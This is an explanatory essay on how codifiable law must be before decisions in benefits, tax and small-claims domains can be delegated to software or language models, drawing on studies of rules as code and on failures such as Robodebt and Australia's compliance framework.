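# Which kinds of decisions can be safely delegated to AI: evidence from benefits systems, small claims and online tribunals

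## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

Automated decision-making is the use of software to settle questions about people's rights, money and duties that an official or a judge would otherwise settle, such as who gets a benefit, how much tax a person owes, or whether a customer must pay a contested bill. Governments adopted it gradually. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) traces the change in the Netherlands, where early office computers mostly printed out what officials had already decided. Later systems supplied standard paragraphs of reasons, then worked out a decision for the official to check. During the 1990s, agencies also automated the entry of the forms. In the United States, *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) found that computers were ending people's food stamps and Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), often with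 no official taking part in the decision.

Many people think a machine can safely make a type of decision if lawmakers can write exact rules for it, but that a person should decide when the law calls for judgement.

A mother registers the birth of her son. Her country pays 80 euros a month for every resident child under 18, so she is due that amount for him.

A landlord keeps 600 euros of a deposit because the wooden floor is scratched. Under tenancy law, tenants pay for damage they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but not for ordinary wear, and an adjudicator may reduce the sum if full payment would be unjust. The tenant kept a dog for four years. The floor was old, and the tenant says the marks by the door were there when the tenancy began.

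Most people would let a computer pay the mother but would want a person to look at the floor. They would probably give the wording of the two laws as the reason, but that explanation may be wrong or incomplete.

### The parts of a decision

Either case involves at least six tasks. Someone has to find the governing rule, establish the facts, apply the rule to them, tell the person the outcome and the reasons, hear objections, and correct any mistakes. In *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government*, Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021) describe the earlier tasks when they say that officials decide based on data, rules, and their own reading of the situation. American lawyers call the later tasks due process, and Citron's main complaint was that agencies had automated the outcome but neglected the notice and the hearing.

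An agency can delegate each part of a decision separately, and the Dutch child benefit scheme shows how uneven the result can be. According to Zouridis and colleagues, the Social Insurance Bank, which runs the scheme, gathers few of the facts itself. The municipality registers a birth and passes the record on, the Bank's system prepares an application, and the parents check it. In 2014, a computer decided 77% of cases without passing them to a person, and this share is the scheme's coverage. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the system had flagged possible fraud or because the case involved another country and the database lacked the data.

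Notice was weaker, because when a child turned six or twelve the system changed the amount in the background, and parents received the underlying decision only if they asked for it. Correction worked worst. Neither the child benefit system nor the income tax system that the same researchers studied handled retroactive changes well, and staff could not delete the code for a decision the agency had withdrawn, so they could only attach a note that it was wrong.

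The machine's share of a piece of work also varies. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina, 2026) uses a scale borrowed from Boos. At the low end, the software prepares information and an official decides. Further up, it suggests a decision that an official must approve, or carries out a decision unless an official steps in. At the top, nobody can step in. A decision is fully automated if it takes effect without a person having considered the case, and this can happen below the top of the scale. An official may have the power to override the machine's result, meaning to replace it with a different one, but never open the file. The claimant is then no better off than if the official had no such power.

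### Rules, standards and discretion

Legal norms differ in how much they settle before a case arises. A rule fixes its conditions in advance, such as that the mother's son must be under 18. A standard, such as the tenant's duty of reasonable care, gets its content only when someone applies it to a case. Discretion is a lawful power to choose among several outcomes, such as the adjudicator's power to reduce the landlord's claim. Standards and discretion differ in what counts as an error. An adjudicator who calls a careful tenant careless has made a mistake. But if one adjudicator reduces the 600-euro claim to 400 euros and another reduces it to 300, they may both be acting lawfully.

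Rules also leave some cases undecided, and the usual explanation comes from the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A motor car is plainly a vehicle, but it is much less clear whether an electric toy car is one. Hart called this "open texture", meaning that general words apply easily to most cases but leave others unsettled. Better drafting can reduce the number of unsettled cases but cannot eliminate them, because lawmakers do not know every combination of facts that will arise and have not decided what they want in the cases they never imagined. The people who wrote the ban decided that quiet mattered more than cars but never weighed it against children's toys, so somebody has to make that choice when the toy arrives. Hart granted that fixing the meaning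 of "vehicle" in advance makes the rule more certain, but said it settles future cases "in the dark". Anyone who programs the ban has to fix the meaning this way, since the program must do something with the toy car, even if it only sends the case to an official.

The American legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that Hart had conceded too little. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, retells Fuller's counterexample, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but nobody can tell whether the ban covers it without asking what the ban is for. If Fuller was right, no case is plain on the words alone, and any file that looks routine might raise the same problem. For an agency with millions of files, the practical question is how often that happens. Schauer explains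 that Hart was arguing against a school of lawyers who had studied hard appeals, which are not typical cases, and concluded that law in general was uncertain.

Hart also explained that fixed rules suit some areas because one easily recognised feature matters so much there that hardly any other circumstance would change the verdict. Killing is a rough example, with a short list of exceptions such as self-defence. Fixed rules suit the duty to take care less well, because whether a precaution is worth taking depends on how much harm or inconvenience it would cause in the circumstances. Stopping to look at a junction is usually a trivial inconvenience, but the delay could be fatal if a passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital.

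Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice as a matter of cost. A rule usually costs more to create, since somebody must work out its content beforehand. A standard costs more each time a person tries to discover what it demands and each time an adjudicator applies it. Write D for the extra cost of creating the rule, s for the cost of applying the standard to one case, r for the cost of applying the rule to one case, and n for the number of cases. Leaving the cost of wrong decisions aside, the rule pays when

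n × (s − r) > D

If the rule costs a million euros more to create and saves 50 euros a case, it breaks even at 20,000 cases. The Dutch child benefit, with just under two million claimants, is far above that number, but a detailed code on dogs and wooden floors would probably apply to too few cases. Software pushes r towards zero and adds the price of the system to D, so it strengthens the case for rules where volumes are large. *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (Young, Bullock and Lecy, 2019) makes a similar point about AI in government, that it typically pays only when there is enough work to cover the fixed cost of design.

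Kaplow distinguished the timing of a norm from its level of detail. This distinction is relevant to the common complaint that rules cover some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should cover. *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell, 2021) gives an example. In 1960 the US aviation regulator barred everyone aged 60 or over from piloting airline flights because the risk of heart attack rises with age. The rule grounded many pilots whose hearts were healthier than those of younger colleagues. A more detailed rule, based on several measures of health as well as age, would have grounded fewer of them.

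Lawmakers can therefore increase a domain's codifiability, the degree to which one can state its law in advance as exact conditions and outcomes, with no judgement left for the individual case. Deciding who is too disabled to work could be an open moral judgement, but the US Social Security Administration turned it into a five-step procedure. The last step includes a grid that gives a yes or a no for each combination of age, education and physical capacity. Bell notes that insurers do something similar with car accidents. Liability in court depends on whether each driver acted reasonably, but insurers settle claims in bulk by asking who broke the traffic laws. A grid gives every claimant a definite answer, but that answer may not be the one legislators intended.

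### Three kinds of software

Rule-based automation applies conditions that people have written, such as "if the child is resident and under 18, pay". Anyone can in principle trace a result back to a line of the program, but the two Dutch systems had been added to for so many years that even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process.

Statistical prediction scores a case by patterns in past cases. The programmer no longer has to model the world, because the software finds correlations by itself, and these need not make sense to anyone. Bell imagines a system that predicts a person's taste in shoes from the fruit they buy for breakfast. Such software suits decisions that depend on what will happen, such as whether a licence applicant will keep to professional standards. It is much less suited to disputes about the past, because patterns across ten thousand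 tenancies do not show what one floor looked like four years ago.

A language model is an AI system trained on text that can read a case file and write a reasoned decision. In 2021, Bell presumed that machine learning was ill-suited to conflicting witness accounts because it was unclear what the data inputs would be. Language models remove that obstacle because they can take witness statements as written. But they still have only the statements to rely on and cannot inspect the scene.

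### The claim as a hypothesis

The codifiability claim, in testable form, is that automated decisions will be more accurate and more legitimate in more codifiable decision domains. A decision domain is a class of cases under the same law and with the same purpose, such as unemployment benefit or small debt claims. A decision is accurate if it matches what the law, correctly read, requires on the true facts. Where the law grants discretion, a decision is accurate if the law allows both the outcome and the reasons for it.

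Legitimacy covers both legal authority, meaning whether the law empowers this body to decide in this way, and acceptance by the people the decision binds. A decision can have one without the other. On legal authority, Calo and Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that the justification for giving agencies power is their expertise and nimbleness, so an agency that surrenders both to software weakens its claim to that power. This argument would hold even if every output were correct. On acceptance, Coglianese and Lai (2022) report in *Assessing Automated Administration* that customers who have been through eBay's fully automated dispute system are more inclined to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. These customers accepted a system with no public authority, but they were free to shop elsewhere, whereas benefit claimants cannot choose a different state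 to handle their claims.

The hypothesis would be undermined if delegation failed in highly codified domains, which would show that exact law is not enough, or if it succeeded in weakly codified ones, which would show that exact law is not necessary. A fair test therefore has to cover both kinds of domain, including benefit formulas such as those behind Australia's Robodebt scheme and everyday disputes like those heard by British Columbia's online Civil Resolution Tribunal. Researchers also have to rate how codifiable each domain is before they look at the results. Otherwise, a defender of the hypothesis could explain away every failure by saying that the law was not exact after all.

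Counting scandals also can't show which decisions are safe to delegate, because governments automate some kinds of work more than others. In their review of 21 empirical studies, Putri and Syahrina found that automation was strongest in highly standardised work, especially the administration of job-seekers, while policing and the courts kept more human judgement. Because standardised work is automated more, it should produce more failures in total, even if its failure rate is low. The review includes only one study on policing and one on courts, and it records what happened to officials' discretion, not whether the decisions were right.

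The hypothesis also makes it easy to confuse exact law with easily known facts. The mother's case looks so safe because it has both. Suppose the state pays a supplement to anyone who earned less than 400 euros in each fortnight of the year. Applying that rule takes no judgement, but an agency that holds only an annual income figure does not know what the person earned each fortnight, however carefully the rule is drafted. In Coglianese and Lai's starker example, whether a defendant drove a red Corvette through a particular crossing on 23 July is a precise question, but no large dataset of past events can answer it. Facts can also be clear when the rule requires judgement. A landlord and tenant may both accept a video of the dog scratching the floor and still disagree about whether a careful tenant would have put down a rug.

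Under the Dutch child benefit law, a computer handled claims for children born in the Netherlands, while claims for children born abroad often went to a civil servant. Sometimes this was because translating the law into code was too complicated or expensive, but often it was because the data did not exist in digital form. For the domestic cases, agencies relied on one another's records, mostly without checking their content, and expected citizens to report mistakes.

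### Where the disagreement lies

Of the main writers on the subject, Young and colleagues stay closest to the codifiability claim. They rank tasks by the discretion needed to do them well, from issuing parking tickets to intervening in a domestic dispute, and recommend automation at the low end. Where tasks are less structured, data scarce or outcomes hard to define, they would have AI support an official's decision. They acknowledge that nobody knows at what level of discretion the machine starts to do worse than the person. On their account, the machine is cheaper for any separate task it can complete, and its cost advantage does not shrink as discretion rises. A finance ministry will therefore see savings well past the point where quality has begun to fall. They also accept automation where the quality of officials' judgement varies widely, a reason that has little to do with how exact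 the law is.

Citron uses the wording of the law to identify decisions that should stay with people. A provision indicates discretion if it says an official "may" do something, makes the official weigh conflicting aims, or lets people plead circumstances no programmer could foresee. She favours automation where consistency matters more than discretion, or where human bias is the greater danger. She largely accepts the objection that officials bring their own prejudices, since a prejudiced official will repeatedly harm the same group, while a coding error tends to affect people more randomly. Her remedy is software that structures officials' judgement by listing the relevant factors and making them enter reasons and weights. She also worries that agencies will change policy to suit the software, and cites an account from Massachusetts in which IT specialists talked officials out of benefit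 policies that would have been expensive to automate.

She argued in 2008 that software inherently applies rules, because it fixes the outcome for each set of facts beforehand. That is true of rule-based automation, but a language model can apply "reasonable care" to a file although nobody has defined the term for it. Anyone who wants to keep standards with people can therefore no longer assume that machines are unable to apply them, and has to show that they should not. Existing law does not settle the matter in her favour either. Covilla, in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, finds that the legal frameworks of the European Union, the United States and Spain do not prohibit AI in discretionary decisions, though Covilla wants stricter conditions on reasons and judicial review.

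Coglianese and Lai argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022) that the right comparison is between a digital process and the human one it would replace, and that the human one is often poor. Results in American disability claims differ markedly from one official to the next. In the Netherlands, before automation, officials gave women students smaller grants because they assumed the women could sew their own clothes. Coglianese and Lai also cite a bail study estimating that machine learning could cut jailing by up to 42% with no change in crime. Bail is a weakly codified decision, so a result like that would count heavily against the codifiability claim. However, it is an estimate of what would happen, and it measures success by crime and jailing rates, which is a narrower test than whether each decision was lawful.

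Before any comparison, their test requires adequate resources, sufficient data, a match between that data and the people the system will judge, and a goal stated with mathematical precision. Fairness and reasonableness fail the last condition if they are left vague. They too therefore require precision, but in the software's objective rather than in the wording of the law. The comparison is also harder to run than it sounds, because someone must first establish the right answer in a sample of cases to find out which process errs more.

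Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens question the assumption that a routine automated decision contains no discretion. They argue that discretion has moved from the official at the counter to the people who write the software, link the databases, choose which data to use and judge which loopholes in the legislation need repair. They also see benefits in this change, because processing became faster and fairer in many respects and the prejudices of individual officials no longer affected decisions. They found that political control over IT specialists was quite limited, although ministers and senior managers still have to approve changes.

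Other researchers dispute where the discretion went. Zouridis and colleagues themselves cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that front-line staff in such agencies kept their discretion and that the systems merely hid it. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, denies that discretion happens in the algorithm itself, and fears that the algorithm restricts people whom the legislature expected to use their judgement. The remedy depends on who is right. Supervising programmers more closely will do little if the real choices occur when a clerk decides how to enter a case, and it will not restore a power to make exceptions that the system has removed. Even in the mother's claim, somebody first had to decide whether "resident" includes a boy who spends half of each year with his father abroad.

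## Writing a legal rule as a program

Much of the work of turning law into software is making decisions like the one about the boy who lives half the year abroad. Turning law into software is usually called "rules as code", which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines as an official version of rules in a form computers can process. The Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), a Georgetown University report, uses that definition for American benefits. Most projects translate existing law, but in others drafters write the legal text and the code together.

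### From the statute to running software

A coder first has to choose which provisions to encode, and these are rarely in one place. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) examines a question that Korean banks and agencies have to answer, whether a company was a small or medium-sized enterprise on a given date. The test mainly compares a firm's average revenue over three years with a ceiling for its industry, but applying it requires at least five provisions in four layers: the statute, a government decree, the decree's annexes, and the addenda at the end of amending laws. One addendum from 2014 let firms that qualified under the old test keep their status until 31 March 2018, an exception that the main text of the statute does not mention.

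Bae wrote the rule as a program and compared its answers with 10,901 yearly disclosures of status in listed companies' annual reports. For 2015 to 2017, the program agreed with 83 to 86% of the disclosures without the addendum and 89 to 90% with it. Changing the revenue ceilings mattered much less. When Bae applied the 2025 ceilings to 2015 to 2023, the size test's agreement with the disclosures moved only from 85.3% to 85.8%.

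Next, the coder defines the terms. Ordinary legal language leaves out conditions that readers supply for themselves, but a program uses only the conditions written into it. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ban on running in a quiet area. A coder may think it obvious that the ban does not apply to someone in a wheelchair, and so never write that condition down.

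Many ambiguities become visible only when somebody tries to write the conditions. Take an invented benefit: "A parent receives 600 euros a month, less half of any earnings above 400 euros in that month." As a program, it might look like this:

```
income  = total wages that arrived in the month
excess  = the larger of 0 and (income - 400)
payment = the larger of 0 and (600 - excess / 2)
```

The first line contains a choice. "Earnings in that month" can mean wages that arrived in the month, but it can also mean wages for work done in the month:

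```
income  = total wages for work done in the month
```

Suppose a mother's employer pays her 800 euros on the last day of every month. This year 30 April falls on a holiday weekend, so her April wage arrives on 2 May and her May wage on 31 May as usual.

| | April | May | Both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages that arrived | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Benefit on that reading | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Wages for work done | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
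| Benefit on that reading | 400 | 400 | 800 |

She does the same work for the same pay, but one program gives her 200 euros less than the other because, on the first reading, she cannot use April's 400-euro allowance or carry it into May. Neither programmer has made a mistake in logic or arithmetic. The first reading is also easier to apply, because payroll records show when an employer paid a wage, while under the other reading the agency might have to ask which weeks the wage covered. A programmer with a deadline could easily choose the first reading for that reason alone.

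Someone with authority to interpret the law ought to make this choice, but often nobody with that authority knows it exists. Colorado's benefits system decided cases using more than 900 rules that had never gone through the public consultation American agencies use when they make rules. Calo and Citron's *The Automated Administrative State* recounts that the system ended breast cancer patients' Medicaid because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. It also required caseworkers to ask applicants whether they were "beggars".

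The coder must also write the exceptions and specify which rule overrides which. Cristani and colleagues use a logic built for this purpose. For example, one rule forbids U-turns at traffic lights, but a second permits them where there is a "U-turn Permitted" sign. The coder records that the second rule overrides the first when both apply.

In Cristani and colleagues' method, the coder then tests the program by writing some scenarios, deciding each one, and comparing those decisions with the program's. A mismatch sends the rule back for review. This catches slips, but it can miss a misreading of the law, because the coder will make the same mistake in the program and in the expected answers. Bae got around that problem by checking the program against disclosures from companies, which had never seen Bae's reading of the law. Companies can misreport their own status, so a mismatch does not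 prove the program wrong. In a sample of 60 mismatches, about a third pointed to ownership requirements that the program left out, and about a quarter to a grace period that a firm had used before the data began.

After launch, someone has to update the program when the law changes. In American tax law, the relevant amounts change every year. Bae tested 2,000 synthetic American tax returns and found that applying the previous year's law changed the tax by 1% or more on half of them.

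### Several coders, one law

If the text of a legal rule alone determined whether it could be coded, different people coding the same precise rule should produce programs that decide cases alike. Speed limits are among the most precise legal rules. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti had 52 programmers automate one. They were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, with no legal training, and each worked alone. They had two weeks, a set of speed limits, and the speed readings from a Toyota Prius on a commute of about an hour.

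The researchers gave them different instructions. One group was to enforce the letter of the law and another its intent. A third received a written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and a spoken briefing on it, according to Ars Technica (2013), in *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"*. Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, gives the most striking result: the "letter" group issued 498 tickets for the 66-minute drive and the "intent" group issued one. The driver had rarely gone over the limit, and never by more than 10 miles per hour. Across all the programs, the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit, as Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, reports in *Strict-ish liability?*

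The student programmers all had the same readings and could see when the car was above the limit. But they had to decide how many offences a continuous stretch of speeding contains, and whether to tolerate small excesses. Lawmakers had never needed to say where one offence ends and the next begins, because a police officer with a speed gun measures one moment and writes one ticket. One reason for some tolerance is that the car went over the limit on hilly ground even with the cruise control set exactly at it. When the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive under their own programs, almost all said no. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) mentions one who said yes, if she could secretly exempt herself.

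The gap between 498 tickets and one overstates how much coders disagree, because the researchers had told the two groups to do different things. Adding one sentence, such as "consecutive readings above the limit count as one offence", would also remove most of the gap, but someone has to notice that the sentence is missing.

Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, asked three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of the Australian Copyright Act over two weeks in late 2020, working up to 7.5 hours each week. In the first week they worked separately on the exceptions that let people use a protected work for study, criticism, parody or news. They started the second week with a two-hour meeting where they agreed on key terms, such as how to name "copyright exists in this work", and then separately coded the sections on what copyright covers and what infringes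 it. The researchers measured how many terms and how many whole rules each pair of coders had in common, first in the files as submitted and again after tidying up names, tenses and faulty structure.

| Average overlap between two coders | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Whole rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Whole rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

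These figures overstate how much the coders disagreed, because the measure compares the text of the rules rather than the decisions they would produce. Two rules can look different but decide every case alike. For example, "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two. One coder also used a single term for "research or study" where another used eight narrower ones. The meeting probably helped, but the coders worked on different sections in the second week, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from it. There were only three coders, so the percentages may not apply to other teams.

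Some of the differences came from the law itself, which contained grammatically ambiguous sentences and lists that were not exhaustive. Witt and colleagues think lawyers can resolve many of these problems by studying a provision's context, purpose and case law, but not those caused by uncertainty about the facts. Even a careful team's interpretation is provisional, because Australian courts make the final decision on what a statute means.

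In Bae's Korean data, a single ambiguity changes the result for 189 of the 10,901 disclosures, or 1.7%. Korean firms that outgrow the ceilings normally keep their status for a three-year grace period. The 2014 addendum takes this period away from the firms it protects, but it is unclear whether they lose it permanently or only while the addendum protects them. Bae found no court decision or official guidance on the point. Of the 189 disclosures, 130 matched the stricter reading and 59 matched the lenient one. An agency that automated either reading could report a very low rate of disputed results, even though its choice of reading would determine the outcome for 78 firms.

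### Language models as coders

Since 2024, researchers have been testing whether language models can do the coding. The Georgetown team had GPT-4o and two chatbots work on the rules of Medicaid and SNAP (food assistance) in seven US states. They concluded that the models could help to produce code but needed outside knowledge and human supervision wherever the policy had complex logic. In one experiment, when asked for all of a programme's eligibility conditions at once, the models' answers scored 84% for being current and specific to the state, but only 40% for completeness. Omissions are especially dangerous in code because a program with a missing condition still runs normally. The two scorers were not experts in the states' policies, and the models are now far out of date.

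Results were similarly modest in tax law. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) had models translate both the statute and the facts of a case into a logic program, without an expert's translation to work from. All the larger models solved at least 10% of the cases this way. Of the methods tried, this one worked best for OpenAI's o3, and the paper predicts that better models could eventually encode entire legal systems.

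Newer models write short rules reliably. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model drafted a rule from one sentence of policy, and the researchers checked it against six test cases the model had not seen. All five attempts produced a rule that passed every case, though in two of them the model first had to fix a syntax error. Models were worse at checking long rule sets. When a set of 64 rules included one that could never apply, they found it only two or three times out of ten, whereas an ordinary program that checks the structure of rules found every fault the researchers had planted.

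Bae's test was harder because the models had to handle the layers and dates of the Korean law. In November 2026, four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote the rule from different selections of the legal texts. No selection worked best for all four. For three of them, the texts chosen by Bae's search tool gave clearly better results when Bae graded against Bae's own program, but the lead was smaller when the standard was the companies' disclosures. A model can therefore seem to have got the law right when it has partly reproduced the grader's interpretation.

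One of the generated rules also gave correct answers for the wrong reason. The model had not seen the 2014 addendum, so it applied the ordinary grace period to the firms that the addendum protected. Until 2018 this produced the same results as the addendum. After that, the rule would treat firms as small when they no longer were, on the reading that most disclosures support. A tester who used only cases from before 2018 would have approved it.

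Agencies could also skip the code and let a model apply the legal text to each case. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared coded rules with eight models that decided eligibility directly. The frontier models tested on the English-language requirement for British citizenship got every case right, but the small GPT-5-nano got only 48.8% right. Frontier models had trouble with chains of exceptions, as the paper's subtitle indicates. Coding the law also lets lawyers inspect one program before it decides a million cases.

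### Three systems that went wrong

In 2023, American states resumed yearly eligibility checks for Medicaid after a pause during the pandemic. Federal rules require states to first try to renew each person automatically, using data they already hold. Children usually qualify at higher family incomes than their parents do, so a state can often renew a child even when it cannot renew a parent. But in many states, the software tested the household as a whole. If it could not confirm one member's eligibility, the state sent the family a form, and if nobody returned it, everyone could lose coverage, including children the state could have renewed automatically. In September 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency in charge, announced that about 30 states had this fault and that nearly half a million people would regain coverage.

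The West Point students had to decide what counted as one offence because the law did not define it. The states did not face that problem, because the law required them to test each person. The rule was clear and required no judgement, but their software still applied it incorrectly.

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who repeatedly miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. At the last stage, an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, the agency had to cancel the payment if there was no such excuse, and the software did so as soon as the official recorded that finding. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may" in the law, so the official also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned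 up later that day. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that the software went on cancelling payments as before, and by July 2024 had done so unlawfully for 964 people.

An official might well have chosen to cancel some of these payments, but the cancellations were unlawful because nobody had considered the alternative. Some countries allow full automation only where officials have no discretion. Under such a law, the new word alone would have required the automatic cancellations to stop.

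According to the Ombudsman, policy staff at the employment department saw the amendment as a better description of existing practice. They assumed that the department's lawyers knew about the automation, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording would do. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting on the draft as "critically important", but then accepted that nothing would change. The department tested its software against its own business rules, and the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had tested it against the statute. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else, and the department took almost ten more months to stop the cancellations.

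Maintenance can also introduce errors. Two faults in the same system had kept some people in its penalty phase for too long. When the department fixed them, it introduced another fault, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people.

In England, the government lost a court case even though its software had followed the regulations. Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, counts the wages that arrive in each monthly assessment period. Four working single mothers had paydays close to the end of their periods. When payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, their employers paid early, so two wages were counted in one period and none in the next. Like the mother in the invented example, they could not use an earnings allowance in the month without a wage, and their payments varied widely from month to month.

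In 2019 the High Court held that the regulations did not require the department to count the wages in this way. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal rejected that interpretation and accepted the department's, so the program had applied the regulations correctly. But the court also held that the minister had acted irrationally, and therefore unlawfully, by not making an exception for such a predictable problem. Later that year the government amended the regulations so that officials could move one of the two wages to another period.

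### Where codifiability comes from

Some law is hard to code however well people draft and maintain the program. Bae also examined German rules under which hospitals must perform a minimum number of certain procedures each year. The minimum is a number, but insurers must also judge whether there are "justified substantial doubts", which is a standard. Over four years, the share of hospital sites below the minimum that insurers found entitled to continue rose from 34% to 64%, a change that no coder could have worked out from the minimum alone.

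In most of the other cases, though, codifiability depended on how people wrote and interpreted the law. The speed limit needed a definition of a single offence, which lawmakers could supply in a sentence. The Australian penalty was highly codifiable until Parliament changed one word. Codifiability therefore depends on a provision's wording at a given date and on how people have answered the questions it leaves open. It can be high for one provision and low for another in the same decision domain.

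This makes the codifiability claim harder to test than it seems. A researcher who rated domains by the wording of their statutes would rank the speed limit among the easiest to codify, but 52 programmers showed how much that wording leaves out. A better test would be to have several lawyers code the law separately, run their programs on the same cases, and count how often the outcomes differ. A low count would show that the law is exact enough to automate. This test would not have revealed the problem in Johnson, because coders who followed the Court of Appeal's reading would all have produced the same irrational result.

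## Getting the facts the rule depends on

The program in the Universal Credit case at least had the right facts, because its data included the date of every payday. Other programs apply a correct reading of the law to wrong facts.

### Where the facts come from

Agencies often get the facts from the person the decision is about. This costs the agency little, and the person usually knows the facts best, but an agency that relies on it will miss changes that nobody reports. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays British Child Benefit, may receive a claim for a newborn and then have no contact with the family until the child is 16. HMRC estimated that fraud and error cost it £270 million in 2024–25, or 2.0% of spending on the benefit. Most of this came from changes that families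 had not reported, such as a move abroad.

Employers, banks and other agencies also supply records. A claimant cannot easily falsify these, but the organisations create them for other purposes. An employer reporting to the tax office has to get the year's wages right but may have no reason to record which fortnight each payment covered.

An agency that combines two sets of records must also work out which entries refer to the same person or firm. Australia's Robodebt system sometimes failed to recognise an employer's name and counted the same wages twice, according to the overview by the Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the scheme (reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). Finally, officials type in facts from forms and phone calls. If someone enters 2,000 instead of 200, the program will process the figure like any other.

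Small error rates matter more when a decision needs many facts. If each fact is right with probability p, and errors are independent of one another, the chance that all n facts are right is

pⁿ

If a decision depends on ten facts that are each right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. About one decision in ten therefore uses at least one wrong fact. A benefit that depends on income in each fortnight needs 26 income figures a year, and the chance that all 26 are right is 0.99²⁶, or about 0.77.

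The formula tends to overstate the number of wrong decisions, because real errors are rarely independent and some are too small to change the outcome. An employer who misreports one fortnight, for example, will probably misreport others, so the errors are concentrated in fewer files. But it shows why an agency can have good data on every item and still get many cases wrong.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was the Australian government's system for recovering benefits it believed it had overpaid. Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depended on their actual income in each fortnight, so that someone would get help in any fortnight when they earned nothing. The Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, had the income people had declared and could get their yearly wages from the tax office, but it did not know what they had actually earned in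 each fortnight.

The department had compared these two sources for years, and it used to treat a discrepancy as a reason to enquire. Each year, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read the file and contacted the person, and if that did not explain the difference, they required the employer to provide more detailed pay information. They sometimes averaged a person's wages, but only in limited circumstances, and often the person agreed that the result was about right.

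Robodebt replaced most of this work with an automated procedure:

1. The system compared the wages reported by the employer with those the person had declared.
2. If the figures differed, the department sent a letter telling the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole tax year.
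4. It recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and raised a debt for any overpayment it found, and the department could add a 10% penalty.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit, earning nothing. Her employer correctly reports wages of A$26,000 but gives the whole year as the period of employment. For illustration, say that the first A$150 of earnings in a fortnight (the free area) does not affect the benefit, and that each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents (the taper).

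| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Overpayment found per fortnight | None, as she received no benefit | A$425 |

Her averaged earnings exceed the free area by A$850, and the A$425 is half of that. Over 13 fortnights it comes to A$5,525, and the penalty would add A$552.50, although she owes nothing.

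Now suppose a man earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, claimed benefit for the last 13 fortnights, and declared no earnings. He does owe A$5,525. His employer also reported A$26,000 for the year, so nobody could distinguish the two claimants using only the annual figure, however good their software.

Averaging therefore works for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits do not have. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judge noted that their work may be casual, part-time or intermittent, and thought this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness for the Royal Commission, wrote in The Conversation that averaging suits students especially badly because the academic and tax years differ. Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with its MiDAS system,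 which spread quarterly earnings over weeks.

The department argued in its defence that people could correct the figure. But to do so they had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, and the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. Many letters went to old addresses. Staff had left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online, because the expected savings depended on keeping officials out of the process. Some people logged on and confirmed the employer's annual figure, which was correct, without any warning that the system would then average it and bill them.

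In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that averaging would decide most cases. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaged earnings.

When someone does not answer a letter, the agency learns nothing about what they earned. Robodebt treated silence as if it confirmed the averaged figure. Previously, an officer would have asked the employer, and the department still had the legal power to do so.

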